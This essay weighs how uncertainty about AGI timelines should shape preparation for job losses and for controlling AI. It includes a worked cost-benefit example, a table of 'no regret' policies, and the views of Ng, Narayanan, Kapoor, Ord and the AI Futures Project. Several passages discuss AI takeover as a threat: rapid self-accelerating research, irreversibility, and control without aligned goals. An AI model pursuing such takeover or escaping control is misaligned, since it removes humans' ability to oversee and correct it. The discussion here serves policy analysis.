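AGI also seems less distant than it did. In "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short" (*Rising Tide*, April 2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, writes that the prospect of human-level AI in the 2030s "should be jarring". As Toby Ord summarises her argument in *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), people with short timelines before ChatGPT thought AGI might be 10 to 20 years away, and they argued that we should start preparing because it could take that long. Many people with supposedly long timelines now give the same 10 to 20 years. Toner's point doesn't apply to every sceptic, since Ng still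 thinks AGI is decades away, according to Huxiu's *吴恩达：AI改变的是任务而非岗位，技能错位才是年轻人就业难题* (2026).

Laws, education and research can all take many years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, so lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. People who want the debate now can cite how long the law took, while those who would rather wait can cite its first draft, which did not cover the technology that people now worry about most.

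Education takes longer still. A child who starts school at five in 2026 will turn 18 in 2039. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply about a one-in-five chance of AGI by the end of that year, even though the median forecast is 2050. Universities are also slow to change their courses. Huxiu reports Ng's complaint that they still prepare students for the jobs of 2022.

Research on controlling AI needs people who have had time to learn the subject. Ord recalls in his essay for Forethought that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of people working in it. People also need time to think of ways to verify treaties. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he says the United States and the Soviet Union needed a way to prove they were getting rid of bombers. Eventually someone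 suggested sawing the planes in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people who dismiss similar checks on AI have often spent less than a day on the problem.

Slow progress gives governments time, but they don't always use it. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan argues that policymakers should have used Waymo's years of testing to work out how to compensate workers who would lose out. Instead, some people are now trying to ban self-driving cars that are already on the road.

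### A preparation that takes eight years

A government adviser might put her median date for serious economic disruption at 2050 and still see a 10% chance of it happening within eight years, by the end of 2034. She wants a new system of income support and retraining, which would take eight years to build and wouldn't help anyone until it was finished.

Even if work starts now, there is a 10% chance that disruption will come first. If her estimate then rises evenly to 50% by the end of 2050, it will gain 40 percentage points in 16 years, so each year of delay adds 2.5 points to the chance of being late.

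| Work starts at the end of | System is ready at the end of | Chance that disruption comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2034 | 10% |
| 2030 | 2038 | 20% |
| 2034 | 2042 | 30% |
| 2042 | 2050 | 50% |

If she starts eight years before the median date, her own forecast implies a 50% chance that she will be late.

Whether she should start now or in 2034 also depends on how much harm the system would prevent and what it would cost to act early. The extra cost includes interest on the money, the risk of having to redesign the system and any damage that a badly aimed policy does in the meantime. Starting now is better if:

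extra chance of being late × harm the system would prevent > extra cost of acting early

| Case, all with a median of 2050 | Extra chance of being late | Harm prevented | Expected loss from waiting | Extra cost of acting early | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 points | $500 billion | $100 billion | $30 billion | Start now |
| Smaller harm | 20 points | $50 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion | Wait |
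| Expensive early action | 20 points | $500 billion | $100 billion | $150 billion | Wait |
| More confidence in a late date | 2 points | $500 billion | $10 billion | $30 billion | Wait |

In the last case, the adviser gives disruption a 1% chance by 2034, 3% by 2042 and 50% by 2050. The median is 2050 in all four cases, but she should start now in one and wait in the other three.

She can also do part of the work early. Suppose that spending $1 billion now to draft the law and test the payments in one region would cut the later building time from eight years to four. If she started building in 2034, she would finish in 2038 instead of 2042. In the original example, this would lower her chance of being late from 30% to 20%, a gain worth $50 billion on average. Even with the smaller harm, or with more confidence in a late date, the gain would be worth about $5 billion. *Radical Optionality*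 similarly recommends that governments build the capacity to oversee AI now while leaving open exactly how they will use it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for catastrophic risks. They point out that car insurers can count past accidents, but nobody has a useful record of past AI catastrophes. Experts' guesses therefore differ enormously. Constantin reports that in 2023 Ng put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about one in 10 million over a century. According to NDTV Profit, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. With a world population of 8 billion, Ng's estimate implies about 800 expected deaths and Hubinger's implies more than 800 million.

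One objection is that no government can set a budget from numbers like these. The objection is weaker for jobs, because economists can study earlier waves of automation. People who decide to wait are also relying on a guess about probabilities, even if they never write it down. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual, because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt then.

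### Jobs and takeover have different deadlines

Ng didn't mean his Mars comparison to dismiss the debate about jobs. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports a talk in which he made the comparison and also predicted that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years". He suggested a basic income or, if Americans weren't ready for that, paying people to study. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported his view that hype about evil AI was hiding the more serious issue of job displacement.

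He has since become less worried about jobs. In NDTV's *Keep Learning New Skills, Jobs Will be There*, from October 2026, he says AI isn't good enough to eliminate most of them. But he still calls retraining a big challenge and wants to prepare people for the jobs of 2028 and beyond.

Job losses can begin in one occupation long before AI can do all desk work. They depend on what AI costs and how quickly firms reorganise around it. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) argues that no laboratory breakthrough will suddenly put everyone out of work, because organisations take decades to adapt. If so, governments will probably see job losses rising in employment figures while there is still time to respond. They can also correct a poor retraining scheme later, although that won't give people back the years they spent out of work.

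The risk of an AI takeover depends on what AI can do, what it aims to do and how much power people give it. AI could pose that risk before it is much use to most employers. In his July interview, Ord compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still lacks the experience to run Apple or become a partner in a law firm. He thinks the AI might need six months to 20 years to become competent at senior jobs. Low unemployment would therefore be poor evidence that takeover was far off.

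Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that superintelligence is a coherent idea, but they make a similar distinction for human misuse of AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They estimate that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If a hospital needs three years to secure its computers, it has to start before a new hacking ability appears.

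There may also be less warning before a takeover. Ord worries that AI which speeds up AI research could fit five years of progress into one, leaving little time to learn from smaller accidents. People might also be unable to reverse a takeover, whereas they can usually repeal a bad employment law. For both reasons, it makes sense to start work on control earlier than the likely date of a takeover alone would suggest. The reasons to start early on jobs are more that training takes a long time and that some people are already struggling to find a first job.

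### Measures for short and long timelines

Someone who isn't sure when AGI will arrive can begin with measures that would be useful whether it comes soon or decades from now. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "no regret" policies. The table combines several of their proposals with others that follow from the arguments above.

| Measure | Mainly for | Which timelines it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Collect better figures on how firms use AI and what happens to their staff | Jobs | Both |
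| Set up income support that begins automatically when job losses rise | Jobs | Both |
| Make companies report AI incidents, and protect whistleblowers | Control | Both |
| Improve computer security in hospitals, schools and power grids | Misuse and control | Both |
| Hire more technical experts into government | Jobs and control | Both |
| Save as much as possible before one's skills lose their value | Jobs | Short |
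| Design emergency plans around today's leading companies and chips | Control | Short |
| Redesign school and university courses | Jobs | Long |
| Found research fields and begin government careers that take a decade or more to pay off | Control | Long |

Whether the measures in the last four rows make sense depends on when AGI arrives. Narayanan describes people in Silicon Valley who are trying to get rich before AI makes their skills irrelevant. If AI turns out to help workers more than it replaces them, he thinks these people will have missed the best time in history to build skills. Someone who starts a ten-year career in government takes the opposite risk, because AGI could arrive sooner than they planned for.

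Even so, long projects keep some of their value if AGI may come soon. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within that time. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have, and may still be the best use of an author's time. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's version of *Broad Timelines* replies that most people should still concentrate on short timelines, where they can do more good because fewer people are working on the problem now, the risks are greater if AGI comes soon, and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles today's. Ord answers that governments and the safety community should together cover every plausible date, while each person works on the one they are best placed to influence.

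The value of a few measures depends more on what kind of AI arrives than on when. Narayanan and Kapoor support open models, which anyone can download, because such models spread power and help defenders. They admit that open models might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course.

### What the sceptics recommend

Sceptics who expect AGI to take decades still want governments and companies to act. Ng wants companies to keep finding and fixing faults in AI, as engineers have done with aeroplanes, and wants the law to hold the people who direct an AI responsible for what it does. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reports that he considers cybersecurity a real risk and wants better testing and safeguards.

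Kapoor and Narayanan ask for much more in their 2026 essay, which recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and paying security experts to find weaknesses in public systems as well as technology companies' products. They admit that many agencies would have to cooperate, which the American government is bad at. A review in the online law journal Jotwell adds that their case against drastic rules doesn't apply to laws about present harms, including the displacement of workers.

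Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks these precautions aren't enough. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without making sure it shares their goals. If the group is right about control, better security and incident reports would help but would not be enough to prevent a takeover.

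Ord is the clearest example of someone who doubts short timelines and still supports drastic action. His median estimate for transformative AI is 2038, and he thinks AI probably won't improve itself explosively. Yet in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* he calls for a moratorium on superintelligence until society finds a compelling reason to lift it. He admits that a ban could backfire if companies kept adding computing power and waited just below the limit, ready to race once it ended. To prevent this, he suggests extending the restrictions to the few companies that make essential chip-manufacturing equipment.
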